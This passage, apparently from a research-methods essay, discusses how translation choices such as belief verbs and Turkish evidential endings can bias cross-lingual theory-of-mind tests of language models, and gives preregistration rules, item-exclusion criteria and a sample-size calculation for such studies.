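A translator can also make a question easier without making a mistake. The English verb "think" doesn't reveal whether a belief is true. Mandarin has a neutral verb, *xiang*, but also *yiwei*, which implies that the belief is false, as Liu, Wellman and colleagues (2008) explain in a meta-analysis of false-belief studies on Chinese children. Turkish has a similar pair, *düşünmek* and *sanmak*. The questions put to 316 children in *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding of their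 own representational change over others' false belief* had to account for this difference.

When the story has only two containers, a question with *yiwei* can reveal the answer. The verb implies that John is wrong about where the book is, so a model that knows the book's location can pick the other container without considering what John saw.

Shatz, Diesendruck and colleagues (2003), in *The influence of language and socioeconomic status on children's understanding of false beliefs*, compared preschoolers who spoke Turkish or Puerto Rican Spanish, which have explicit terms for false belief, with preschoolers who spoke English or Brazilian Portuguese, which don't. The terms affected children's answers about what a character thinks but not about where the character will look. A "look for" question is therefore safer for comparing languages. The published Chinese example from XToM uses this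 kind of question, so a belief verb is unlikely to explain the low first-order scores.

Turkish also has verb endings that show whether a speaker witnessed an event or only inferred or heard about it. In *Evidentiality and Second-Order Social Cognition*, Arslan (2012) studied 68 children and 10 adults and found that learning these endings had no effect on understanding false beliefs. That result concerns how the ability develops, but in a test for a language model, an ending could still reveal that a character did not see the object move. Translators should therefore use the same endings in the true-belief and false-belief versions.

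Models are sensitive to the choice of verb even within English. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) found that "thinks" made models attribute more false beliefs even to characters who knew the truth, as Trott and colleagues had also found. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) asked ten models whether a user held a belief that the user had just expressed. The accuracy gap between true and false claims varied with the verb, from 50 points in favor of true claims to 14 points in favor of false ones. This range is partly explained by the inclusion of negated verbs, such as "don't think". Still, a translator's choice of verb could plausibly produce a gap as large as many of the gaps in XToM.

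To measure the effect, the experimenter can write each story with both verbs and let the character see the move in half of the versions. A model that reacts only to the verb will report a false belief when the story uses *yiwei*, even if the character saw the move.

### What to register

A multilingual study adds several choices to an ordinary preregistration, and each could create or remove a gap.

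| Decision | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Languages | Test English, Chinese, Turkish and Bangla, and report all four |
| Origin of the items | Native speakers write an equal share in each language |
| Translation | Two people translate and a third checks; no error may remain in words that determine the answer; belief verbs are neutral |
| Prompt and reasoning | Instructions are in the language of the story; a second condition asks the model to reason in English |
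| Exclusions | Drop an item from every language if fewer than 90% of native speakers answer it correctly in any of them |
| Smallest gap that counts | 5 points in D, with the same analysis repeated in log-odds |

If people find an item confusing in one language, the experimenter has to remove it from every language. Removing it from only that language would make the remaining items there easier on average. The experimenter should use people's answers to decide which items to exclude, because dropping items that the models fail would hide the effect under study.

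The number of questions a study needs depends on the smallest gap it must detect. If belief accuracy is 80% in English and 75% in the other language, and fact accuracy is 90% in both, D is 5 points. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 1,650 questions of each kind in each language, if questions are not paired with their translations. With 300 of each, roughly the size of the ToMi and FANToM parts of XToM, the smallest detectable D is about 12 points. Pairing would lower both the number of questions needed and the smallest detectable D, provided the researcher keeps the individual answers.
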